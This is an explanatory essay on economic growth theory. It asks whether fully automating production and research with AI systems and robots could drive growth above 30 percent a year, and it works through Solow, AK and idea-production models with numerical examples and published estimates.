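# Machine Labor That Can Be Manufactured: Whether AI and Robots Would Make Economic Growth Explosive

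## The argument and the growth concepts it uses

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the quantity of goods and services that people produce. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson's (2021) study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. One explanation for the slow pace is that workers can't be manufactured. A company that wants to double its production can order a second factory and more machines, but it must also find people to run them. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, this limit would disappear because companies could build workers as well as factories.

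*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the boldest version of the claim, estimating that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that the lack of new workers is the critical constraint on physical production. Growth theory provides the concepts needed to assess the claim.

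### Inputs, investment and returns to scale

Output is everything an economy produces in a year. Statisticians usually measure it as gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the planet. It depends on three inputs. Capital is the machines, buildings, computers and other equipment produced earlier. Labor is work, which so far means human work. Technology is the methods and ideas that determine how much output a given amount of capital and labor yields.

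Capital wears out or goes out of date, and the depreciation rate is the share lost each year. The reinvestment rate is the share of output that people put into building or replacing capital instead of consuming it. If K is capital, Y is output, s is the reinvestment rate and δ is the depreciation rate, the capital stock changes by sY − δK over a year.

An input is accumulable if people can increase its stock by investing output in it. Machines are accumulable, but land and, in a modern economy, human labor are not. Economists treat labor as fixed in the sense that the workforce may grow, but not because a firm decides to spend more on it. "AI labor", meaning work that AI systems do on computers, or with robots when the task is physical, would be accumulable because equipment does the work.

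Returns to scale describe how output changes when all the inputs under discussion double. Returns are constant if output also doubles, and increasing if it more than doubles. If capital and labor both double while technology stays the same, output should double, because one could build a copy of every factory and staff it the same way.

### Why machines alone stop adding much

In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), the American economist Robert Solow built the model that most later work extends or disputes. A small version with invented numbers shows the problem. It has 1,000 workers, and output equals K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form with constant returns to scale. Each machine costs one unit of output, people reinvest 20 percent of what they produce, and 5 percent of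 the machines wear out each year.

| Machines | Output | Reinvested | Worn out | Net new machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 2,000 | 1,260 | 252 | 100 | 152 |
| 4,000 | 1,587 | 317 | 200 | 117 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

Eight times as many machines produce only twice the output, because the same 1,000 people have to run them all. But wear rises in proportion to the number of machines. At 8,000 machines, all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops.

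Even if people reinvest 40 percent instead of 20, growth stops again once the stock reaches about 22,600 machines and output about 2,830. In his 1987 Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow stated the general result that a higher saving rate makes an economy richer and lets it grow faster for a while, but the permanent growth rate of output per worker depends entirely on technological progress. In the example, if better methods yielded 1 percent more from the same inputs each year, growth in output per worker would settle at about 1.5 percent a year, since a richer economy can also afford more machines.

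The American record fits this fairly well. Output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949. Solow attributed about seven-eighths of the increase to technical change, which he defined broadly enough to include better-educated workers, and one-eighth to extra capital per worker. He cautioned against using such figures for more than a qualitative conclusion and an order of magnitude. The two shares are also not fully separate, because much new technology reaches production only inside new machines.

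Everything here depends on an assumption that Solow stated in a footnote to the 1956 paper: "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor." Suppose instead that it can, and that a machine worker costs the same as an ordinary machine and wears out at the same rate. An economy starts with 1,000 of each and produces 1,000 units of output a year. Reinvesting 20 percent of output adds 200 units of equipment to the stock of 2,000, an increase of 10 percent, while wear removes 5 percent. The economy therefore grows by 5 percent a year, and it keeps growing at that rate even when it is a hundred times larger, because each ordinary machine still has its worker. If 80 percent is reinvested, the growth rate is 35 percent. Economists call this pattern AK growth, after the equation in which output is proportional to capital.

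Explosive growth does not mathematically require machines that replace workers perfectly. Solow had already pointed out that with some production functions, capital per worker can grow without limit even with a human workforce. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. In many of the models Davidson reviewed, growth takes off once the elasticity between capital and labor rises above 1, which means roughly that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large one, can replace any given worker.

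### Growth rates, doubling times and the word "explosive"

A quantity that grows exponentially rises by the same percentage every year and so doubles at equal intervals. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous growth rate, the rate at which growth compounds at every instant. Newspapers and statistical offices instead report the percentage rise from one year to the next. The difference between the two rates hardly matters at 3 percent but does matter at 70 percent, and the literature uses both conventions.

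| Rate per year | Doubling time if it is a year-on-year rise | Doubling time if it is a continuous rate | Size after ten years of year-on-year rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 23.4 years | 23.1 years | 1.3 times |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 2.3 years | 14 times |
| 70 percent | 1.3 years | 1.0 year | 202 times |

In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the second 10, the third 5 and so on, the intervals add up to 40 years, after which output would be infinite on paper, which is impossible in a real economy. Davidson answers that any model holds only within limits, and that this one would break down at some physical constraint but still be informative about the years before.

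Davidson set the threshold for explosive growth at more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, and most of the later literature has kept it. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) made it more exact by requiring a year's output to exceed 130 percent of the highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. Thirty percent is about ten times the recent rate. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and expected 3.1 percent in 2026, ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). China's rapid expansion averaged 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu required a tenfold rise in the growth rate that lasts at least a decade. Clancy calculated that income per person would then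 grow 20 percent a year for ten years, which amounts to some 90 years of ordinary progress in a decade.

"Explosive" in this usage refers to speed and says nothing about acceleration. An economy that grew by a steady 35 percent would qualify, while one that sped up from 3 percent to 6 would not. There is also a mismatch of units. Binder counts physical output and declines to convert it into GDP, on the grounds that goods made entirely by machines would become so cheap that the conversion would lose its meaning. A doubling of steel, machinery and robots in a year is therefore not the same thing as 100 percent growth in GDP, and one cannot set the two figures directly side by side. (Readers may also want to know that much of this literature has a common source of money. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, which is Open Philanthropy under a new name, and Open Philanthropy supported Erdil and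 Besiroglu's paper.)

### Two claims that are easy to run together

The more modest claim assumes no further advances in technology after the first capable machine worker. Machines do all the work of production, including making more machines, so the economy grows by copying itself. Growth is then fast but steady, as in the example above, because copying the whole stock takes the same time however large the stock is.

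The other claim adds research. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a machine. A programming language, for example, does not run out when more programmers use it. Doubling the factories and machine workers already doubles output. If the machine workers also do research, doubling them also doubles the number of researchers, whose discoveries every factory can use, so output more than doubles. The larger output pays for still more machine researchers, and growth can speed up.

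A feedback loop can exist without making growth speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces one such loop, in which more capable AI raises output, and the output pays for more computing power, which makes AI more capable again. Growth keeps accelerating on its own only if the loops together are strong enough to pass a threshold, and each new discovery may take more effort than the last, which would weaken the loops.

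*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed the economic models on both claims and found stronger support for the first. Automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself. Much of the case for very fast growth would therefore hold even if AI never produced new ideas, although popular accounts tend to focus on AI scientists.

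### What each claim needs

Both claims need full automation, meaning that machines can do every necessary task at a cost no higher than a person's. Clancy explained why automating "nearly every" task may not be enough, using the example of an assembly line whose slow stations set the pace however fast the others are. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced people move to the other half, the work takes half as long, a large gain that happens only once. Binder replied that such a gain can be large enough to matter. If people must still handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people, assuming that everyone could retrain for that task.

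The two claims also differ in which tasks count. For an economy to copy itself, machines have to mine, smelt, build and assemble, but they don't have to replace doctors or babysitters. For growth to accelerate, they must also do research, including the experiments. Models that divide production into tasks, and the history of earlier automation, show what happens when people still do some tasks, but not whether machines will master those tasks too. In a longer technical treatment, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that forecasts of slow growth are in effect forecasts that full automation will not happen, which makes them claims about technology more than economics. That seems right, but it leaves open whether full automation will happen.

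Machine workers must also be cheap, and their owners must reinvest much of what the workers produce. The cheaper the workers are, the less reinvestment is needed. If a machine worker in the example above cost as much as ten ordinary machines, an economy that reinvested 80 percent of its output could grow by only about 4 percent a year, even with the best possible mix of machine workers and ordinary machines. Erdil and Besiroglu made a similar calculation for the United States, using 165 million workers, $70 trillion of capital and a weight of 0.7 on labor in production, and holding technology fixed. By their formula, growth passes 30 percent a year at a reinvestment rate of 20 percent if the equipment to replace one worker costs no more than about $15,000. At a rate of 50 percent, the limit rises to about $56,000. The formula assumes that depreciation is small compared with 30 percent a year,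 so both limits would be lower if the equipment lasted only a few years.

Evidence on cost comes from the prices and working lives of robots and computer chips. Input-output tables, the national accounts of what each industry buys from the others, show how much other equipment must grow alongside the machine workers. Reinvestment is harder to judge from present behavior. Binder estimates that people now consume about four-fifths of output, but this is partly because extra factories would have no staff, and machine workers would remove that reason. Estimates of reinvestment must therefore rely on theory about how people weigh consumption now against consumption later, and on some evidence from countries with unusually high saving.

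Solow observed that assuming constant returns amounts to assuming there is no scarce resource, such as land, that investment cannot increase. An economy that doubled every year or two would quickly test this assumption, and figures on ores, fuels and building sites help estimate how soon such resources could limit growth.

Only the accelerating version depends on adequate returns to research. Extra research effort has to improve technology enough for each round of growth to produce a larger one, even as discoveries become harder to make. Evidence on this comes from the long record of population and invention, from the millennia when more output did lead to more people, and from modern measurements of how much progress additional researchers have produced.

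## Growth models in which machines replace workers

### How AK growth works

An economy of machines and machine workers can keep growing at the same rate because nothing in it becomes scarcer as it expands. Trammell and Korinek write the extreme case, in which machines can take over any job from people, as

Y = AK + BL.

L is the number of human workers, and B is what each produces in a year. K is the capital stock, which now includes robots and the computers that run AI systems, and A is the output one unit of capital produces in a year without human help. If a machine takes one unit of output to make, A is also the number of new machines each machine can build in a year.

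The capital stock changes by sY − δK, as before. Putting AK + BL in place of Y and dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital:

sA − δ + sBL/K.

The human workforce is fixed, so the last term shrinks as capital accumulates, and growth settles at sA − δ. Unlike in Solow's model, output per machine never falls below A.

Suppose that capital is worth three years of output, so A is one-third, and that 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. The rates below are continuous.

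| Share of output reinvested | New capital (sA) | Growth after wear (sA − δ) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 6.7 percent | 1.7 percent | 42 years |
| 50 percent | 16.7 percent | 11.7 percent | 5.9 years |
| 100 percent | 33.3 percent | 28.3 percent | 2.4 years |

The bottom row gives the upper limit on growth because it assumes that nobody consumes anything. Its rate amounts to growth of 33 percent a year, just past the threshold for explosive growth. At this value of A, full automation would therefore fall well short of explosive growth in any economy where people still consumed much of what it made.

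Growth is faster if A is higher. With half of output reinvested, it reaches 30 percent a year if capital is worth about 1.6 years of output instead of three. A depends heavily on the price of machine workers. Under a rearranged version of the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu applied to the United States, an A of one-third corresponds to a machine worker that costs about $130,000. At $15,000, A would be about 1.5, and reinvesting only 20 percent of output would give continuously compounded growth of 25 percent a year after subtracting wear.

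Human workers still earn B each, but their share of income, BL/(AK + BL), falls toward zero. If people and machines each produced half of output at the start, A were one-third, and half of output were reinvested, labor's share would drop to 10 percent in about 12 years and to 1 percent in about 32. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell finds the same tendency in every standard model of automation once automation goes far enough. His explanation is that once machines can do everything people do and outnumber them, the machines will earn more for their owners than people earn.

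Growth is steady only while A is constant. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) adds technological progress at a constant rate g, so the growth rate becomes g + sA − δ and rises each year along with A. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and people reinvest half of output, growth starts at 12.7 percent and reaches about 29 percent after 70 years. The acceleration is slow because the pace of progress is fixed from outside the model, and it becomes much stronger if machines also do the research.

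### How easily machines must replace people

The argument does not require machines to replace workers perfectly. The table shows how output changes as one worker gets more machines, starting from one machine and one unit of output. Each case uses a standard production function that gives workers and machines equal weight, and the cases differ only in the elasticity of substitution.

| Machines per worker | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
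|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, adding machines can at most double output. At 1, adding machines can raise output without limit, but output per machine falls toward zero, so wear eventually offsets investment. At 2, output per machine never falls below 0.25, and that minimum replaces A in the growth formula.

Even with an elasticity above 1, growth lasts only if the floor times the reinvestment rate exceeds depreciation. With an elasticity of 1.25 in the same example, the floor is 0.03, so an economy that lost 5 percent of its capital a year would stop growing even if it reinvested all its output.

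Most estimates for existing economies lie below 1. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They argue that this average is too high, partly because of publication bias, the tendency of some results to reach print more often than others. According to Havranek, correcting for this bias lowers the average to about 0.5. Correcting for two questionable choices of method as well lowers it to 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu used a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from a different review.

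We would expect a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor when machines need operators. There is also indirect evidence against an elasticity above 1. Capital per worker has risen enormously since the Industrial Revolution, which with such an elasticity should have made growth accelerate and labor's share of income collapse. Trammell and Korinek point out that neither has happened in rich economies.

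But these estimates are based on machines that cannot do most jobs, so they are weak evidence about an economy with machine workers, though they are good evidence that capital alone doesn't drive growth today. *Industry 4.0?* (Growiec 2023) links the elasticity to technology. If some essential mental task always needs a person, human thinking and software remain complements, with an elasticity below 1. If software can eventually do every such task, the elasticity rises above 1, and accumulating programmable hardware can sustain growth. On this view the elasticity depends on how far automation has gone, so economists can't use today's figure to predict whether automation will be completed.

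### When robots become worth building

Even if machines could do every job, firms would not build them until doing so was profitable. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes ordinary computers, which make workers more productive, from machines intelligent enough to replace workers. In his model, the intelligent machines are too expensive at first, so wages rise with output, as they do now. But computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually a dollar spent on an intelligent machine earns as much as a dollar spent on an ordinary computer. Firms then start to build both, and human wages fall along with computer prices, although people could still grow richer if they owned the machines.

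With the numbers Hanson chose, output grows by 4.3 percent a year before the change and 45 percent after it, so the doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. If customers insisted on human service for jobs that account for a fifth of labor's original weight in production, the doubling time would be 27 months. Most of the jump comes from the assumption that computer prices halve every two years. If prices stopped falling, Hanson's formula would give growth of only about 4 percent, even with machine workers.

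Some of Hanson's other assumptions favor fast growth, namely that capital never wears out and that new machines are ready at once. He also assumes, less favorably, that doubling the workers, machines and computers together raises output by only about 70 percent. Hanson cited his own extrapolation of historical growth as well, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to begin doubling every one or two years. He attached large uncertainties to that estimate, and 2025 passed without any such shift.

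In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek give a simpler version that doesn't need falling computer prices. The price of robots is fixed, and they become worth buying as wages rise. Suppose a robot costs $500,000 and does one person's work, while ordinary equipment earns 10 percent a year before wear. Equipment worth $500,000 then earns $50,000 a year, so a firm is better off buying the robot once the annual wage passes $50,000.

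After that point, capital and labor are interchangeable at the margin. Firms that want more work done can spend equipment money on robots, so adding capital no longer raises wages. Technological progress can still raise them, but with the usual weight of one-third on equipment, wages fall if robots improve more than three times as fast as technology in general.

On the ordinary growth path in this model, wages keep rising while the return on equipment stays the same, so the wage must eventually reach the threshold, whatever the robot costs. For a robot priced at $5 million, the threshold is a wage of $500,000, which would take 116 years to reach if wages start at $50,000 and rise by 2 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth and a plunging labor share will probably come at some point, whether or not present data show any sign of it.

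Reaching the threshold does not immediately make growth fast, however. In the $500,000 example, capital earns 10 percent when robots first become worth buying, so A is 0.1. With 5 percent depreciation, an economy that reinvested everything would grow by only 5 percent a year until better technology raised A. If the price of robots instead fell suddenly to $50,000, A would rise to about 0.46, and reinvesting half of output would give growth of 18 percent a year. Growth is therefore much faster when automation results from cheaper robots than when it results from higher wages.

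### When machines make only the machines

Machines may be able to run factories long before they can do everything that consumers pay for. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, show that the sector that makes robots is decisive. Their condition for lasting growth, which they call self-replication, is roughly that robots and machinery can produce more robots at a limited cost without human workers.

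In one worked example, making robots takes machinery and labor, with an elasticity of substitution of only 0.5. Even with unlimited machinery, one unit of labor can produce at most two units of robot services. If a robot does less than half of a person's work, a unit of robot services cannot produce even one new unit, so the robot sector cannot sustain its own growth and long-run economic growth is zero. If a robot does more than half, each unit can produce more than one. Then, provided that some households are patient enough to save, robots multiply, the economy grows without technological progress, and labor's share of income tends to zero.

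The example also qualifies the rule about elasticities. Machinery and labor are poor substitutes in the robot factory, but growth continues because robots supply the labor. Capital can therefore drive growth even if the measured elasticity between machinery and labor is low in each industry, as long as robots can replace people in the tasks. Ray and Mookherjee find that wages may even rise forever in such an economy if there are always some occupations where people are productive enough relative to robots.

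Trammell and Korinek consider a narrower case in which machines take over the production of capital goods while people remain necessary for consumer goods. They use a Cobb-Douglas function to describe how capital and labor produce consumer goods. Consumption then grows at the growth rate of capital multiplied by capital's weight in that function. If capital grows by 11.7 percent a year, as in the middle row of the first table, and its weight is one-third, consumption grows by only 3.9 percent a year. Labor keeps two-thirds of the income from consumer goods. If capital and labor were harder to substitute for each other than in a Cobb-Douglas function, consumption would grow only as fast as technology made workers more productive.

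They put this case aside because the constant labor share depends on an elasticity of exactly 1. The case still matters for interpreting claims such as Binder's yearly doubling, because an economy could double its stock of machines quickly while the supply of meals, lessons and medical care grew much more slowly.

### Land and other fixed inputs

Robots need somewhere to stand, as well as energy and ores. Suppose that output depends on technology, on capital that can do all the work, and on a fixed amount of land, in a Cobb-Douglas function. Call capital's share of income a, so that land's share is 1 − a. The growth rate of output is then the growth rate of technology plus a times the growth rate of capital. On a steady path, capital and output grow at the same rate, which gives

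growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − a).

Progress of 1 percent a year produces growth of 1.5 percent if capital's share of income is 33 percent, and 20 percent if its share is 95 percent. The difference is large because extra output is invested in capital, which produces more output, and this effect fades more slowly from round to round when fixed inputs matter less. The 33 percent share describes an economy like today's with a constant population, where labor is the main fixed input. Trammell and Korinek use 95 percent for an automated economy, since natural resources now earn less than 5 percent of income and their share isn't noticeably rising.

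Growth can take a long time to reach the steady rate of 20 percent. If capital is initially worth three years of output, people reinvest 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, growth in the automated economy begins at 2.6 percent and takes about a century to reach 10 percent. If machine workers are cheap enough for capital to be worth only eight months of output, growth begins at about 25 percent and gradually falls toward 20 percent. The formula for steady growth doesn't show which of these paths an economy would take.

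The Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that capital can always make up for a shortage of land, though less and less effectively. If land or energy is harder to replace than that, it will eventually limit output, and its owners will receive nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is far off in physical terms. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, and rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the crust, so they could be extracted with enough energy.

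If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would exhaust a 5,000-fold margin in about 32 years. That margin would still allow an enormous expansion before sunlight became the limit, but it does not show that mines and power plants could keep up.

### Automating one task at a time

Factories have been automating work for more than 200 years without explosive growth. Aghion and colleagues offer an explanation based on complementary tasks, which all have to be done and cannot easily replace one another. Machines can do some of these tasks, and only people can do the rest. When machines become abundant, the tasks they do become cheap, and spending shifts toward the tasks that still need people. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described how sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share of the economy.

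If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the human share of tasks approaches zero without reaching it. It might fall from 10 percent to 5 and then to 2.5. Each time the share halves, the same workforce can put twice as many people on each remaining task. Automation then has the same effect as technology that makes workers more productive, and growth is steady. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, growth settles at 2 percent a year and capital's share of income at about one-third, even though machines end up doing almost every task.

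So growth under near-complete automation can resemble that of the last century, but this depends on the pace of automation. In a footnote, the paper credits economist Pascual Restrepo with showing that the model turns into AK growth if automation is fast enough relative to investment. Machines are then no longer plentiful in the tasks they can do, and people and capital become interchangeable at the margin. If the elasticity is 0.5, 20 percent of output is reinvested, capital depreciates by 5 percent a year and capital produces its own value in a year, then automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives annual growth of 2 percent. Above 7.5 percent of the remaining tasks a year, the economy passes into the AK case and grows by 15 percent a year. The same happens at any pace of automation if machines ever take over the last task.

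Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that the steady result also requires automation to be the only kind of technological progress. If machines get better at the tasks they already do, as the combine harvester improved on the tractor, growth or capital's share will generally rise over time.

Partial automation could still bring a burst of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that with an elasticity of 0.5, automating 90 percent of tasks could raise output 100-fold, because the whole workforce would move to the remaining tenth. Output would grow 30 percent a year if this took 17 or 18 years, but less than 5 percent a year if it took a century. The calculation also assumes unlimited machine input in the automated tasks, whereas they estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

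### Whether returns must be exactly constant

AK growth requires output to be exactly proportional to capital. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a think-tank essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls this a knife-edge condition. Diminishing returns eventually set in if the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1, while output accelerates toward infinity if it is above 1. The essay argues that the forecasts by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu follow trivially from this sensitivity, and it describes sustained growth of 30 percent as hard to imagine.

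The mathematics is correct, but the eventual result can take a long time to arrive. The table below compares four economies that differ only in the exponent on capital. Each starts out producing 0.7 units of output per unit of capital, reinvests half its output and loses 5 percent of its capital a year. None has any technological progress. Rates are continuous.

| Exponent on capital | Growth at the start | After 20 years | After 50 years | Output after 50 years |
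|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 30.0 percent | 30.0 percent | 30.0 percent | 3.3 million times |
| 0.95 | 28.5 percent | 21.0 percent | 14.8 percent | 25,000 times |
| 0.90 | 27.0 percent | 15.6 percent | 9.0 percent | 2,000 times |
| 0.80 | 24.0 percent | 9.4 percent | 4.3 percent | 130 times |

With an exponent of 0.95, year-on-year growth drops below 30 percent after about five years, which supports the essay's doubt that such a rate could last. But growth is still around 15 percent half a century later. The row for 0.80 comes closest to the essay's own prediction of a dramatic but temporary speed-up, and even there output rises 130-fold in 50 years.

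Technological progress softens the decline further. By the formula for fixed inputs, progress of 1 percent a year would keep long-run growth at 20 percent with an exponent of 0.95, at 10 percent with 0.90 and at 5 percent with 0.80. Hanson's total of 0.77 was lower than any of these, but his model still produced growth of 45 percent because computers kept getting cheaper. In a separate reply, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that once machines also do research that improves technology, growth can accelerate even with an exponent as low as about 0.68.

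The essay also argues that adding workers brings falling returns, and gives Qatar's treatment of its migrant workers as an example. This would be a good objection if only machine workers were added, but in the AK model factories and equipment multiply along with the workers, so returns don't fall. The essay's example of a pizzeria whose customers tire of pizza is a stronger objection because it concerns demand. Copying every factory doubles the amount of each product, but people who are twice as rich may not want twice as much of everything.

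Erdil and Besiroglu raise a related difficulty. When a human population doubles, so does the number of consumers, and each can keep consuming the same things. Machine workers don't add consumers, so the existing people would each have to consume more, and perhaps better things that nobody has yet invented. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that people could consume far more of the products that already exist. They argue that bringing everyone up to the living standard of the richest residents of their own country would raise output by orders of magnitude in most countries. That would allow a long expansion, although 25,000-fold growth would go well beyond it. They concede that explosive growth would be significantly harder to reach if machines could not also speed up research.

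## Growth models in which machines also improve technology

### How research effort becomes technology

In the models of the previous section, technology stands still or improves at a pace that nothing in the economy can change. To let machines improve it, economists add an idea production function, an equation relating the growth of technology to research effort and to the technology already reached. The usual form comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995:

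new technology per year = θ × R^λ × A^φ.

A is the level of technology, measured so that doubling it doubles output if all inputs stay the same. Economists call this measure total factor productivity. R is the number of researchers, human or machine, and θ is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) captures the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. They help on balance if φ is positive, as computers help chemists, but if φ is negative, discoveries become harder because researchers have already made the easy ones.

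Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, θR^λ / A^(1 − φ). As long as φ is below 1, a research team of constant size produces slower and slower percentage growth. The ratio λ/(1 − φ), referred to below as the returns to research, determines how fast the team must expand to prevent the slowdown. Each time technology doubles, research effort has to double if the ratio is 1, and rise eightfold if it is one-third, which is roughly the figure that several authors take from American data.

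An automated economy has increasing returns because everyone can use an idea at once, and the ratio measures how large they are. Doubling the machines and machine workers doubles output even if technology doesn't improve. At a ratio of one-third, the doubled research effort can also sustain technology that is 26 percent better, so output rises about 2.5-fold in total.

### The condition for unlimited acceleration

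Whether growth speeds up depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of making discoveries. Let a be the share of income earned by inputs that people can accumulate, and 1 − a the share earned by everything else, such as land or human labor. By the formula for fixed inputs in the previous section, output eventually grows at the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − a. If machines do the research and the economy spends a constant share of output on them, research effort grows at the same rate as output.

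The growth rate of technology rises if λ times the growth of research effort exceeds 1 − φ times the growth of technology. Substituting the growth of output for the growth of research effort gives λ/(1 − a) > 1 − φ, or

λ/(1 − φ) > 1 − a.

In words, the returns to research must exceed the share of output that goes to inputs people cannot accumulate. The table shows what happens after technology doubles and capital catches up, assuming λ is 1 and the returns to research are one-third.

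| Share of inputs that people cannot accumulate | Output and research effort | Research effort needed for steady growth | New growth rate of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 percent | 2.8 times | 8 times | 35 percent of the old rate |
| 50 percent | 4 times | 8 times | 50 percent of the old rate |
| 33 percent | 8 times | 8 times | the same |
| 10 percent | 1,024 times | 8 times | 128 times the old rate |

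The bottom row would not happen in one jump, since building a thousand times as much capital takes many years.

This derivation assumes that capital keeps pace with output. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, published a full proof without that assumption. The AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote the proof at his request, and it replaces a faulty one in his 2017 paper with Aghion and Benjamin Jones. The new proof measures capital and technology in units that remove each one's own diminishing returns, so that, apart from depreciation, the growth of each depends only on the level of the other. Growth becomes explosive if the product of the two effects exceeds 1, which is the same condition as before. Depreciation does not change this condition, because it rises only in proportion to capital, and the feedback between capital and technology eventually outgrows it.

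The proof also covers research that machines can only partly do, in which case the exponent on machines is smaller than λ. If machines did half of the research tasks and returns to research were one-third, the left side of the condition would fall to one-sixth.

Trammell and Korinek measure technology by how much it multiplies the work of each person, instead of output as a whole. With human labor at a weight of two-thirds, doubling technology in their sense raises output only 1.6-fold if capital stays the same. Converting to their units multiplies the returns to research by 1.5 and raises the threshold from two-thirds to 1, so the condition is unchanged. Comparing an estimate in one set of units with a threshold in the other leads to mistakes.

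The literature may contain such a mistake. Trammell and Korinek compare an estimate of one-third with a threshold of 1, while Erdil and Besiroglu treat nearly the same number, from the same study, as being in units of total factor productivity. The estimate can be in only one of the two units. If Trammell and Korinek's unit is correct, the lowest exponent on capital that still permits acceleration rises from Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.68 to 0.79. In either unit, the estimate falls well short of the threshold for automated research to be enough by itself.

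### Automating research alone

If machines do all the research but people remain necessary in production, human labor keeps its share of about two-thirds. Returns to research of one-third are then half the level needed for growth to accelerate without limit, and technological growth would eventually fade unless the population grew. Trammell and Korinek find that, with a growing population, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from one-third to one-half of the population's growth rate. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, technology would grow by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent.

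Much faster growth could come first, however. By one estimate, if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. If research effort kept doubling at that pace, then with returns of one-third, technological growth would move toward 28 percent a year. But spending on chips cannot outgrow the economy for long. Americans now spend a little under 2 percent of GDP on information-processing equipment, so even a tenfold increase in that share would pay for only about three doublings, apart from any gains from cheaper or better chips.

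The long-run result depends on estimates from human research, and machines might do better. Human researchers exchange ideas slowly, through speech and writing, whereas one large AI system could work on a problem as a whole, which would raise λ. Such a system might also consider larger combinations of existing ideas than a person can hold in mind, which would raise φ. According to work that Trammell and Korinek cite, the average ability of researchers has probably declined as more people have entered research. Companies could avoid this decline by copying their best model. Returns to research also seem to be higher in computer chips and software than in the economy as a whole. If any of these advantages were large enough, automated research could produce explosive growth even if people still did all the production work.

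However, machine researchers may need information that only real production generates, such as how a new material performs in use, and adding more researchers would not produce it any faster. If experiments have to be done one after another, extra researchers eventually add nothing, and technological growth has a ceiling.

Commercial incentives could also limit growth. A company pays for research because it expects to profit from an invention until a better one replaces it. Faster invention shortens that period and so weakens the reason to invest. In several models of this kind, capital is already the only input to research, yet growth is steady. Aghion and colleagues constructed a case in which partial automation slows growth, because inventions need two stages of work and speeding up one stage shortens the monopoly that rewards the other.

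Trammell and Korinek therefore call the effect of automated research ambiguous. They expect it to matter most by speeding the arrival of machines that can take over production. If those machines arrived soon enough, full automation would begin before the temporary burst ended, and the long-run result for automating research alone would never apply.

### Automating research and production together

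Once machines can also do the work of production, labor can be accumulated like capital. The only inputs that cannot be accumulated are then land and other natural resources, which earn less than 5 percent of income. Growth becomes explosive if returns to research exceed that share, and returns of one-third are more than six times as large. Even poor returns would be enough, so uncertainty about the exponents matters much less than it does when only research is automated.

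In the previous section's example, which leaves out land, growth started at 12.7 percent a year and took 70 years to reach about 29 percent, because technology improved by a constant 1 percent a year. If research effort instead grows with the capital stock, with λ at 1 and φ at −2, technology still improves by 1 percent in the first year. The continuous growth rate reaches about 27 percent after 20 years and 68 percent after 30, and output in the model becomes infinite after about 37 years.

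If λ is 0.5 and φ is −0.5, the returns to research are still one-third, but the date moves back to about year 48. The ratio of the exponents determines whether growth becomes explosive, and their size affects how soon. Better returns to research do little to speed up growth in the first decade, when most growth still comes from copying machines.

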